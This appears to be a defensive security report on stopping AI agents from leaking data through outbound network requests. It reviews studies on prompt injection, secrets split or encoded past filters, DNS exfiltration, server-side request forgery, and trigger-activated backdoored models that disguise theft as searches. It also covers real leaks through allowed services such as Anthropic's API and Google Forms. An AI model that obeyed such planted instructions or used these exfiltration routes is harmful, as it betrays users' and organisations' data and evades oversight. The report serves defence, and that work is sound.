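The researchers ran the experiment on their own machines with invented data. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download, and could make web requests. Its context held sensitive data such as an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. Software then fetched the page and gave the model the page's title, description, text and links, much as a chat program does to prepare a link preview. This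 material included an instruction to send the sensitive data to a server the researchers controlled.

The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body text or link text. They served the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and wrote the instruction so that the data would be sent either in one request or split over four. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

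The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a safeguard that checked only the answer would have missed them. Redirects made almost no difference to how often the agent made contact, but having it send the data in pieces instead of all at once reduced contact from 238 of 240 runs to 185 of 240.

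The figure of 423 is a count of contacts, and some of those requests may not have carried anything secret. The first request contained sensitive data in about 97% of the single-request runs and 26% of the split runs, or roughly 295 runs in all (61% of the total).

In 120 further runs, the pages contained no hostile instructions and the agent never contacted the server. This confirms that the instructions caused the contact in the other runs. These 120 runs don't measure how often a filter would block legitimate traffic, because an agent reading a harmless page had no way to get the server's address.

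### Prompt rules and network rules

Lan and colleagues compared the defences in a configuration where the attack had always worked: body text, no redirect, one request. They ran each defence 30 times.

Two of the defences changed only what the model read. The first was a hardened system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told the model to obey only the user and to treat web content as data. The second put delimiter tags around outside text and labelled it untrusted. The remaining defences were ordinary code that checked each request as the agent tried to send it.

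| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiter tags | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect detection | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy test | 0% | 0% |
| Everything together | 0% | 0% |

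The hardened prompt probably helped, though with 30 runs the true rate could be from about 49% to 81%. The range for the prompt and tags together is about 39% to 73%. The two ranges overlap too much to tell whether adding the tags had any effect.

With the allowlist, the agent accepted the malicious instruction in all 30 runs, as the middle column shows, but could not deliver the data.

The 0% result follows from the design of the test, whereas the 57% measures how a model behaved. The allowlist permitted four domains, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not among them. A working allowlist blocks such a domain every time. The 0% result doesn't cover an attacker who can use a permitted destination, as EchoLeak did with Teams.

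The result for redirect detection is weaker still. This rule blocked numerical addresses, certain domain endings and any address whose path contained one of five suspicious words. One of the words was "collect", which appears in the paper's example addresses for the attacker's server. A real attacker would pick a different word. The comparison also involved no redirects, so it did not test whether the rule could detect them.

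### Inspecting what a request contains

The keyword filter and the entropy test are simple forms of data loss prevention. The keyword filter blocked web addresses containing words such as "password" or "token". It may catch the paper's example key, which contains the word "secret", but real keys are usually strings of random characters.

The entropy test tries to recognise that randomness. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are, in bits per character:

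H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by the i-th distinct character. A string of eight identical letters scores 0, eight different characters score 3, and sixteen different characters score 4. Lan and colleagues blocked any value in a web address that was longer than 10 characters and scored above 4.0, because typical API keys score between 4.5 and 5.5.

That threshold leaves large gaps. Any string of 16 characters or fewer passes, however random it is, because a string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n. Hexadecimal, a common way of writing data with only 16 symbols, can't score above 4.0 at any length, so it passes too. The paper's 20-character example key would also pass, with a score of about 3.85. Lowering the threshold would catch the key, but a harmless file name such as "quarterly-report-2026" scores nearly as high, at about 3.6.

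The reported results for these two filters are also hard to explain. No data got out, but mainly because the agent hardly tried to send any. A filter that acts after the model has chosen its request shouldn't change that choice. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such monitoring is active, but their description of the filter doesn't indicate that the model was told about it. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, but a reformatted secret should have passed the filter and reached the server, and none did. Some other difference between the runs, or in how the researchers counted attempts, seems a more likely explanation. These results are therefore poor evidence that content inspection works.

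### Splitting a secret over several requests

Another weakness of inspecting requests one at a time is that a filter can miss a secret split across several of them. Suppose the agency's agent holds a 20-character key, and an attacker gets the agent to send it in five requests, four characters in each, to be joined up afterwards. Each piece is too short for the entropy test to consider, doesn't match a search for the whole key, and could pass for a page number or a language setting. An allowlist would still block these requests, because they all go to the same forbidden domain.

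*Silent Egress* shows that even a small model will try to send out a secret in pieces, but the paper's figures don't establish how well this works. Its measure, Leak@k, is the share of runs in which any fragment of sensitive data appears among the first k requests. The first three requests include the first one, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But for split secrets, the paper gives a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%, so at least one of these figures is wrong or doesn't match the definition. The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which every piece arrives, but reports no result for it. An organisation would most want to know this rate, because an attacker can do very little with one piece of a key.

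The researchers didn't run the defences against split secrets either. Chauhan and Revankar tested detection of slow leaks more directly in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), using 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each. Each conversation contained four to eight attempts to leak a small part of a secret. Searching each turn for the secret caught none of the conversations, and a safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%. Their own monitor, which estimates how much each turn reveals and keeps a running total, caught 90% without blocking any harmless conversations.

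On average, the monitor flagged a leak at turn nine, when part of the secret might already have been sent. It missed conversations that leaked early and ended before the running total reached the limit, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new session. The researchers also excluded secrets carried in tool requests, the route by which data leaked in *Silent Egress*. Keeping a running total is a sensible way to detect secrets sent in pieces, but a monitor for web requests would need to be tested separately.

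### Back-Reveal: theft disguised as a search

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies a model that has itself been trained to steal data, whereas in the attacks so far, a stranger's text misleads a model that hasn't been tampered with. In this attack, called Back-Reveal, someone trains a freely available model further so that it steals data under certain conditions, then publishes it as a specialist assistant. An agency that has to run its model on its own machines might download one.

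The model behaves normally until a user's question contains certain words common in the user's field, such as the name of a dementia drug together with "memory care". It then looks up what the system has stored about the user, encodes it, and puts it in a web request that looks like a search for reference material, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

Zhang and Pei built three such models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and tested them on invented users. The trigger words set off the theft more than 94% of the time in every configuration. With triggers of two or three words, at most 0.3% of unrelated questions set it off. The models' scores on a general ability test fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary quality check would probably not reveal the tampering.

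The researchers then tested filters that screen search results before the model reads them. Rerankers sort the results by relevance and drop the least relevant. Two security tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, scan for injected instructions. When the attacker's server sent back only relevant information, at least 98.8% of its replies got through. Some replies also contained hints designed to make the model ask the user for more personal details. When the hints were plain instructions, LLM Guard and the rerankers together let 27% of these replies through, but 81% got through when the researchers wrote the hints into the factual text.

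Even perfect filters could not have prevented the first theft, because the data left in the request and the filters examined the reply. A hardened system prompt would also help little, since there is no hostile instruction for the model to resist. CaMeL would lose much of its protection if the planning model were malicious, because that model could write the theft into the program, leaving only the policies to block it.

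Zhang and Pei recommend controlling outgoing requests with a list of permitted hosts, limits on how much a tool can send, and a separation between tools that read stored data and tools that use the network. They tested none of these controls. An entropy test would probably have flagged their encoded data, which is long and uses 64 different symbols, but they point out that legitimate software also encodes its requests, so false alarms would be common.

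"Silent Egress" also argues that an allowlist may be impractical for a general search tool, which is useful because it can reach many sites. This objection is fair for a research assistant but much weaker for an agent that summarises letters and needs only the agency's case system.

### Stronger models and attackers who adapt

*Silent Egress* tested one small model, with the secret in plain view and almost no security instructions. Lan and colleagues chose these conditions to favour the attacker, but they argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably.

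Tests on stronger models give that argument little support. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, a participant had to get the agent to do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below the rates in *Silent Egress*. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance. Participants still succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least occasionally.

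A model's resistance to attack can also change quickly between releases. VentureBeat reported that in tests published in May 2026, attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time before its extra safeguards engaged. All the browser attacks tried on its successor, Opus 5, failed. An organisation that relies on the model's judgement has to repeat its tests after each update, but a rule limiting where the agent can send data works the same way with any model.

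*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), which came out in August, is the study closest to *Silent Egress*. It tested six models, including qwen2.5:7b, in an agent that had a fake secret and an explicit rule against disclosing it. It compared openly worded attacks with attacks that presented the leak as a routine technical step. Qwen leaked the secret in 10% of the open attacks and 62.5% of the disguised ones. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the rate rose from 0% to 40%.

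The same small model therefore leaked almost every time in one laboratory and one time in ten in another, although both used blunt attacks. The explicit rule and the wording of the attacks probably each explain part of the difference. Neither figure would reliably predict how often the agency's own agent would leak.

Rahman and Kim also tried wording the rule differently. When they listed the ways GPT-4o must not pass on the secret and added "in any form", leaks fell from 32% to 0%. When they kept the list but dropped those three words, 49% of the attacks succeeded. So a prompt defence can work very well, but an administrator would have had trouble guessing from the wording which version was safe.

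Their content filters had a similar problem. A filter that searched for the exact secret blocked it when GPT-4o sent it as plain text. When the attacks also asked the model to disguise the secret, half of them succeeded, compared with 57% without a filter. The researchers then extended the filter to decode the disguises they had tried, and the success rate fell to zero. But when they switched to a simple letter-substitution code that the filter wasn't written to decode, the secret got past the filter in all 20 runs.

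On another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, they compared several published ideas:

| Defence | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| A separate input channel for web content | 39% |
| SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injection | 33% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| A planner that never sees the page and a reader that never holds the secret | 0% |

Results varied by about 13 percentage points when the researchers repeated the same test, so the order of the top three rows means little. As in *Silent Egress*, the allowlist was certain to score zero, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. The planner-reader split is a simplified form of CaMeL. With it, the agent still produced a usable summary in nine of ten harmless runs, but summarising a page is an easy case because the steps don't depend on the page's content.

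The researchers also tried the disguised attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 attempts succeeded. The product evidently had some protection that the bare model lacked, but they couldn't tell what it was. Zero successes in 48 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

### From a test agent to a working one

These experiments support enforcing the rule outside the model, where requests leave, and basing it on the destination. Attackers got around prompt rules by rewording the instruction and around content filters by encoding the data, but neither change would get a request to a forbidden destination past a destination rule. Content inspection is still useful as a second check on traffic to permitted destinations, which an allowlist lets through, but it may be unable to read that traffic. In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), network data loss prevention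 detected only two of four simulated attacks, and encrypted traffic to approved services was a blind spot.

The experiments don't show how much useful work a destination rule would prevent. The user in *Silent Egress* always asked for the same summary, and the paper doesn't report how many legitimate requests the allowlist blocked. Rahman and Kim's agent made a single decision and stopped, but a working agent whose request fails may look for another way to finish the job, perhaps through a tool that the filter doesn't cover. Lan and colleagues also left out the domain name system, which looks up the numerical address for a website's name. Those lookups can carry data, so a filter that checks only web requests may miss them.

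Evidence from real deployments is scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only one paper under network egress control. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some agents had even basic network filtering, such as a list of permitted web addresses. More realistic tests are coming. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, has repeated it several times and now offers prizes for successful injections against agents in commercial use.

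An organisation can gather some of the missing evidence itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of strict rules for sites that develop and run AI models, calls for regular exfiltration tests as well as preventive measures. The benefits agency could give its agent a fake key, plant instructions in test letters, and check what reaches a server the agency controls. The tests should try to send the key whole, encoded and in pieces, to both permitted and forbidden destinations. The agency should also run a week of ordinary casework through the same filter and count the legitimate requests that fail.

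## Building an outbound policy: hosted agents in Microsoft Foundry

When an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the customer can filter its traffic only if the vendor provides a setting for it. In September 2026, Microsoft added one to Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. The setting applies to hosted agents, which are programs that a customer writes and Microsoft runs on its own servers. Microsoft first released it as a preview that was not for production use, then made it generally available in November (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

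*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) explains the feature using an invoice agent that looks up suppliers and checks payment records. The agent needs to reach only two services, but a document might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a new library might follow an unexpected address. A check in the function the agent normally uses for web requests wouldn't cover a library that makes its own requests, so Foundry's rules are part of the agent's definition, outside its code.

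### From a draft policy to an enforced one

Microsoft's procedure has five steps:

1. Define the policy. The developer writes an "allow" rule for each of the two services and sets the default action to "deny". Imam recommends starting with exact hostnames, because a reviewer can see what they permit without interpreting a wildcard.
2. Attach the policy to the agent. The outbound rules belong to the same policy as Foundry's content filter. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains that the developer puts the policy's full identifier in the agent's definition, and Foundry attaches the policy when it creates a new version of the agent.
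3. Run the agent in Audit mode and observe which destinations it calls.
4. Switch to Enforced mode, which makes unlisted destinations unreachable.
5. Test one destination that the policy should allow and one that it should deny.

Audit mode is useful because developers rarely know in advance every destination an agent will contact. For example, an agent may download software when it starts. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and isolating programs, advises users of its network rules to include the hosts an agent needs during setup as well as those it needs while running. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* similarly has administrators write the policies before they turn on enforcement.

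The policy doesn't protect an agent in Audit mode, so the benefits agency should run this step with invented letters and fake credentials. The agency should also find out why each destination appears in the log before allowing it. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* reports that agents using Qwen3.8, an Alibaba model, have called invented Alibaba Cloud addresses for reasons nobody outside Alibaba knows. An administrator who copied the whole log into the allowlist would have approved those addresses. The log can also miss legitimate destinations, such as one the agent needs only at the end of the tax year.

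Imam cautions that even in enforced mode, a default of "deny" doesn't block every connection, because Foundry separately allows those the platform requires. The application must still handle authentication and check whether a permitted request makes sense. Some tools run on Foundry's servers rather than inside the agent's program. Wiggers (2026) says in *Five Questions, Five Drills* that these are controlled instead through the platform's list of allowed tools and its approval settings.

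Organisations with many agents can add broader controls. One is Microsoft's managed virtual network, which puts a single boundary around the agents' outbound traffic. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* says administrators can also use Azure Policy, its tool for company-wide rules, to control which destinations hosted agents may reach.

### What each layer of a filter can see

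Suppose the agency's agent fetches a letter from `https://letters.agency.example/incoming/4512`. What a filter can check depends on where it acts.

| Layer | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | The numerical address of the server and the type of service | Which site the agent wants, if several share an address |
| DNS lookup | The name `letters.agency.example` | Connections that use a numerical address directly, and everything after the lookup |
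| Hostname at a proxy | The name of the host the agent asks to reach | The path, method and content of an encrypted request |
| Full request after decryption | The path `/incoming/4512`, the method and the content | Data that the agent has disguised, and traffic that doesn't pass through the proxy |

A hostname proxy is often a good compromise. The agent can only reach the outside network through the proxy, which blocks connections to any host that isn't on the list. AI Agent Assembly, an open-source project, works this way and logs each blocked connection. But once the proxy has opened a connection to a permitted host, it can't distinguish reading one letter from uploading a whole archive.

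To make that distinction, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the agent, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. But the proxy then handles claimants' medical details in readable form, which makes it a target. Any program that doesn't trust the proxy's certificate will also stop working.

Microsoft's *Control egress*, which covers a related sandbox product, describes three levels of traffic inspection. "Full" enforces a default of "deny" and rules about paths and methods. "Partial" can modify requests to selected hosts but doesn't support deny rules, and "None" lets traffic bypass the policy entirely. An administrator who lowered the level to fix a broken connection could easily switch off the protection by accident.

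### Redirects, wildcards and DNS

A redirect is a reply that sends the client to another address. If the agent's code checks only the first address, a page on a permitted site can redirect the agent to a forbidden one. A proxy can block this when the agent follows the redirect, because the second request also passes through the proxy. If a permitted server fetches the second address for the agent, as Teams did in EchoLeak, the proxy can't block that request because it doesn't pass through the proxy.

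Wildcards are easy to misread. In Docker's rules, `*.example.com` matches `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` or `v2.api.example.com`. Matching subdomains at any depth takes two asterisks. Other products may interpret the same pattern differently, so a list copied from one to another may permit more or less than it did before. A wildcard also covers names that other people create under the domain. Many cloud storage services give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard for such a service lets the agent reach an attacker's account too.

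Lookups in the domain name system (DNS) can carry data out even if the firewall blocks every web request. If the resolver, the server that answers an agent's lookups, doesn't have an address stored, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data inside a name that the agent looks up, without the agent connecting to the attacker's server. A name can hold only about 250 characters, which is enough for a password, but a scanned medical report would take thousands of lookups.

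NVIDIA recommends limiting agents to designated, trusted DNS resolvers. This prevents an agent from querying an attacker's server directly, but a trusted resolver that forwards every query will still deliver the data to that server, so the resolver also has to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist. Alternatively, the agent's environment can do without DNS and let the proxy look up each name after checking it.

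This gap can remain even under strict settings in Microsoft's sandbox product. With full inspection, Microsoft blocks all traffic except web requests and traffic to Azure's own DNS service. An agent could still send data out through that service unless another control limits which names the service will look up.

### Requests to internal addresses

An attacker may also want the agent to contact a system inside the organisation. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address that the server can reach but the attacker can't. The server acts as a confused deputy. The target might be an administrative page that has no password because only internal machines can open it.

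Another target is the cloud metadata service, which is available at a fixed internal address on most cloud machines. Programs use it to get temporary credentials for other cloud services. If an attacker gets an agent to request this address, the agent may be able to read those credentials and repeat them in its answer.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested this kind of attack on a ticket-selling website they had built. The site's assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address it was given. An administrative service on the same machine held user records and could delete accounts. The assistant could reach this service, although outsiders couldn't.

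In four of the five attacks, the attacker used the chat window to ask the assistant to check whether an internal service was running, read user records, delete something, or send a request that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and the assistant read it when a customer asked about the concert. The researchers ran each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026, then repeated the tests with a list of permitted addresses in the assistant's prompt.

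| Model | Chat attacks that succeeded, no list (of 40) | Hidden instruction, no list (of 10) | Hidden instruction, list in the prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist in the prompt stopped every attack made through the chat window, but it failed completely with Llama when the review contained a false notice that the administrative page had been added to the list. This allowlist was only text that the model read, so other text could contradict it, whereas posting a review doesn't change a list in a proxy.

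The rise from 6 to 10 doesn't prove that the list made Llama more vulnerable, because the researchers also strengthened the hidden instruction for the second test. They ran all ten attempts in a single conversation, where one success may have made the next more likely. They tested no rule enforced outside the model.

The experiment shows why limiting an agent to reading web pages may not be enough. The assistant's tool could send only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to open a page, but the website's administrative service deleted accounts in response to them. Checking the assistant's answer would not have revealed the attack with the empty reply.

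Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier and that ordinary code build the address from it. The code should also reject redirects and private addresses. At the network level, they would block private address ranges, internal names and the metadata service unless the agent clearly needs them. The administrative service should require a login.

A network proxy can't enforce all of this. When a program contacts another program on the same machine, as the ticket assistant did, the request never reaches the network. The sandbox or the application has to block it, or the organisation can put the agent on a machine with nothing else worth reaching.

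### A policy for the benefits agency

The agency's letter-summarising agent needs very few destinations. Suppose the agency's intake system, which is ordinary software, has already matched each letter to its writer's case. A short policy could look like this:

| Purpose | Destination | Method | Credential | Owner | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the incoming letter | `letters.agency.example` | GET | Token for one letter, read-only | Mailroom manager | 31 March 2027 |
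| Read the writer's case file | `cases.agency.example` | GET | Token for one case, read-only | Head of casework | 31 March 2027 |
| Add the summary to the file | `cases.agency.example` | POST | Token for one case, can add summaries only | Head of casework | 31 March 2027 |
| Send text to the language model | `model.agency.example` | POST | The agent's own identity, for this model only | AI platform manager | 31 January 2027 |
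| Record what the agent did | `logs.agency.example` | POST | Token that can add entries but not read or delete them | Security manager | 30 June 2027 |
| Anything else | All other destinations, internal and external | None | None | Security manager | Permanent |

The rules in Imam's example contain only a name, a hostname and an action, so they could not express most of this table. The two rules for the case system would become one, because both use the same hostname. The case system would have to check the token to enforce the difference between reading a file and adding a summary. Checking there is sensible anyway, since a token limited to one case protects the other files even if the network filter fails.

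The agency also has to record each rule's purpose, owner and expiry date, for example in a register that produces the policy file. Without an expiry date, a rule added for a two-week trial may still be there years later. When a rule expires, its owner has to confirm that the agent still needs it. The owner should get a reminder well beforehand, so that a missed email doesn't stop the agent from working.

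Rule order can also matter. Microsoft's sandbox product applies the first rule that matches. If the agency allowed `*.agency.example` and denied `payroll.agency.example` further down, the second rule would never take effect. Using exact hostnames avoids this problem.

Ideally, the agent wouldn't have access to the tokens. NVIDIA recommends a broker that supplies short-lived credentials for each task, instead of leaving long-lived ones where the agent can read them. A decrypting proxy can hide credentials from the agent entirely. Microsoft's sandbox can insert a header into an outgoing request, and an organisation could use this to add a credential after the request leaves the agent, so a hostile letter couldn't make the agent reveal it.

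### What else has to be locked

A network rule works only while the agent can't alter or bypass the software that enforces it. NVIDIA's security testers therefore consider three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network access except to known-good destinations. This prevents data theft, and it also stops an attacker from opening a remote connection to control the machine.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its workspace. Some files elsewhere on a machine run automatically, and others contain web addresses that an attacker could replace to redirect data.
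- Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace. These files can start programs outside the sandbox, where the network rule may not apply.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An application can inspect a command before the agent runs it, but once that command starts another program, the application can't monitor or control what that program does. Operating-system restrictions cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

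The agency can easily meet the second and third requirements because an agent that summarises letters, unlike a coding agent, doesn't need to run commands or write files. NVIDIA also recommends destroying and recreating sandboxes regularly, so that old credentials and documents don't accumulate in them.

### Policies that fail silently

A broken allowlist often looks like a working one, since an agent with unrestricted access completes its tasks without errors. In Foundry, a single wrong setting can cause this. Imam's example policy has two settings called "mode". The outer one, for the content filter, is set to "Blocking", while the one for outbound traffic is set to "Audit". A reviewer who saw "Blocking" and "Deny" in the file could easily think the policy was already stopping outbound traffic.

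The developer may also forget to attach the policy. According to Microsoft, a hosted agent whose definition omits the policy setting runs without a guardrail. If the setting is present but empty, Foundry applies its default policy, which won't contain the agency's list of destinations. Since the policy is attached to a particular version of the agent, the agency should check after every release that the right policy is attached.

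Other products have similar problems. In September, GitHub released a tool that checks the settings companies use to control its coding assistant. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub as saying that badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". InsiderLLM tested several ways to isolate an agent on Linux. One setup meant to cut off the network let all traffic through, and another interfered with the connections of every other user on the machine.

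Reading the configuration can reveal a missing policy but not a faulty filter. LatticeFlow, which offers automated checks of AI systems, gives an agent's environment full marks if its configuration restricts outbound traffic, but states that this check doesn't verify enforcement. An organisation also needs to send real requests to test the filter.

Wiggers ran a similar test of data access on a small insurance-claims agent that used a model in Foundry. When Wiggers asked the agent to open a salary file, the model declined. Wiggers then bypassed the model and requested the file directly with the agent's credentials, and the storage service refused. Only the second refusal shows that the access control works, because the model might behave differently next time.

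The agency should test its outbound policy in the same way, with a short program that runs where the agent runs but doesn't consult the model:

1. Contact a permitted service and confirm that it replies. Without this check, a filter that blocks everything would seem to pass the other tests.
2. Contact a server that the agency owns but hasn't allowed. The agency should first confirm from another machine that this server is working, since a request to a dead server fails whatever the filter does.
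3. Repeat the second test from a separate program that the first one starts, and again by numerical address.
4. Have a permitted test page redirect to the forbidden server.
5. Look up a unique name under a domain that the agency owns, and check whether the question reaches the domain's name server.
6. Request an internal page the agent shouldn't reach, and the metadata service.

The agency should look at the receiving server's log as well as the error message, because a request may deliver its data even if the reply never gets back. Policy changes can also take time to apply, and Microsoft advises waiting a few seconds before testing a new policy in its sandbox product.

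Removing an agent's access may not take effect immediately. After Wiggers withdrew the claims agent's permission to read files, the agent could still read them for about a minute and made six successful reads. Microsoft documents a delay of up to ten minutes for such changes. For an emergency stop, Wiggers recommends a control that every request must pass through, such as a gateway with a list of disabled agents.

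### Upkeep and broken tasks

An allowlist causes problems when it blocks something the agent needs. Microsoft says that another of its agents, which helps engineers keep online services running, may be unable to install software, open code repositories or use remote tools if an administrator blocks the outbound routes they require. A supplier may also move a service to a hostname that isn't on the allowlist, which breaks any task that depends on it.

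The agency can estimate whether the policy is worth the cost. Suppose someone spends four hours a month reviewing the log and renewing rules, at £60 an hour. That upkeep costs £240. If the filter wrongly interrupts 1% of the team's 2,000 monthly letters, and each interruption takes 15 minutes of a caseworker's time at £30 an hour, interruptions add £150, for a total of £390 a month.

In the earlier break-even calculation, narrower access and egress filtering together cut the loss from a breach by £450,000. The filter would pay for itself at a monthly breach risk of about 0.09% (roughly one breach a century) if it accounted for all of that reduction, or about 0.9% (one every ten years) if it accounted for only a tenth. A tenth is probably the safer assumption, since tokens that open only one case already protect most of the archive.

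The result depends heavily on how often the filter interrupts legitimate work. If it interrupted 20% of the letters, caseworkers would lose 100 hours a month, which is all the time the model saves them. Audit mode lets the agency measure this rate before it starts enforcing the policy.

A research agent is a much worse fit, because an administrator would have to keep adding sites, and staff would soon ask for a wildcard that permits everything. The agency could instead give that agent open access to the web and block its access to case files.

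## When an allowed service is open to attackers too: Claude Cowork

An allowlist of exact hostnames can still let data out if strangers have accounts on a listed service. In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could trick Cowork into sending them a user's files through Anthropic's own API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude.

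Cowork works on a folder the user selects. It runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's machine, and a filter limits the sites this code can reach. The filter had to allow Anthropic's API because Cowork needs it to work.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a user connected a folder of confidential property records, then gave Cowork a document with hidden instructions. Cowork followed them and uploaded a loan estimate to Anthropic's file storage without asking the user to approve the upload. The instructions included the attacker's API key, so the file went into the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

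The filter checked the destination, which was on the list, but not whose account would receive the file. Anthropic's servers couldn't detect the problem either, since the upload looked like any other customer's request. EchoLeak needed a relay to carry data from a permitted domain to the attacker, but here the attacker collected the file directly from the permitted service.

PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates Rehberger's finding to October 2025, about three months before Cowork's release.

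At the time, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison called this unfair to people who aren't programmers. A caseworker at the benefits agency would have had little chance of noticing that an upload to Anthropic, which makes Cowork, was going to the wrong account.

### Anthropic's fix

Anthropic explained its fix in May 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*. A proxy inside the VM now intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token, a temporary credential, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could turn the API into a relay by making Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

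The company now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing contact with a domain also allows the use of every function available there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing the API domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix closes the route PromptArmor found, but it checks credentials only on traffic to Anthropic's API, so any other shared service on the allowlist needs its own check. The fix also presumably depends on the agent's code not gaining full control of the VM, since the proxy runs there. Anthropic says that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the allowlist proxy it wrote itself was the part that failed.

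A more resistant model would still have needed the filter. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so there was no outside text for the model to treat as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the theft.

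By November 2026, Cowork followed the network settings an organisation chooses for all code Claude runs. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that these settings don't apply to web search, web fetching, connectors to other services, or Claude's Chrome extension. An agency could therefore write a strict allowlist, and its agent could still reach outside sites through the browser. Owners can turn off web search and the extension separately. Anthropic's product for government customers uses a single allowlist to control outbound access from Claude's tools, which is easier to reason about.

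*Six practical security and governance steps for adopting Claude Cowork*, a guide by the security vendor Geordie AI, reports that new Enterprise customers start with outbound access off, while Team customers start with access to package managers only. With access off, Cowork can't install anything new, such as a library for reading PDFs. Anthropic still advises users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, which would rule out most of the benefits agency's casework.

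### Other services that attackers can use

A service is multi-tenant when many customers share it and only their accounts keep them apart. Several of the domains that organisations most often allow belong to such services. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) examines four common cases.

| Permitted destination | Why an agent needs it | Why the permission is too broad |
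|---|---|---|
| npm, a registry of JavaScript packages | To download the libraries that a program depends on | Anyone with a free account can publish a package, so an agent could publish private data in one. |
| GitHub | To fetch code and work on the organisation's projects | Anyone can create a public project. An agent could upload data to it or read further hostile instructions from it. |
| `docs.google.com` | To read the organisation's documents | The same domain hosts Google Forms, and an attacker can create a form and read the responses. |
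| `*.amazonaws.com` and similar cloud wildcards | To reach one storage area or server that the organisation rents | Other customers, including attackers, can rent storage or servers under the same domain. |

The Google Forms problem has already caused a leak in a commercial product. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman that became public in January 2026. A hostile email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. The app's content security policy allowed images from `docs.google.com`, and Google Forms accepted the data as part of an image's address. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

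A vendor's default allowlist can contain worse entries. Willison also describes a November 2025 test of Antigravity, Google's coding tool. By default, its browser could open webhook.site, a service for recording incoming requests. In another case, Salesforce's policy still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed. Security researchers registered the domain and received customer data from Salesforce's agent.

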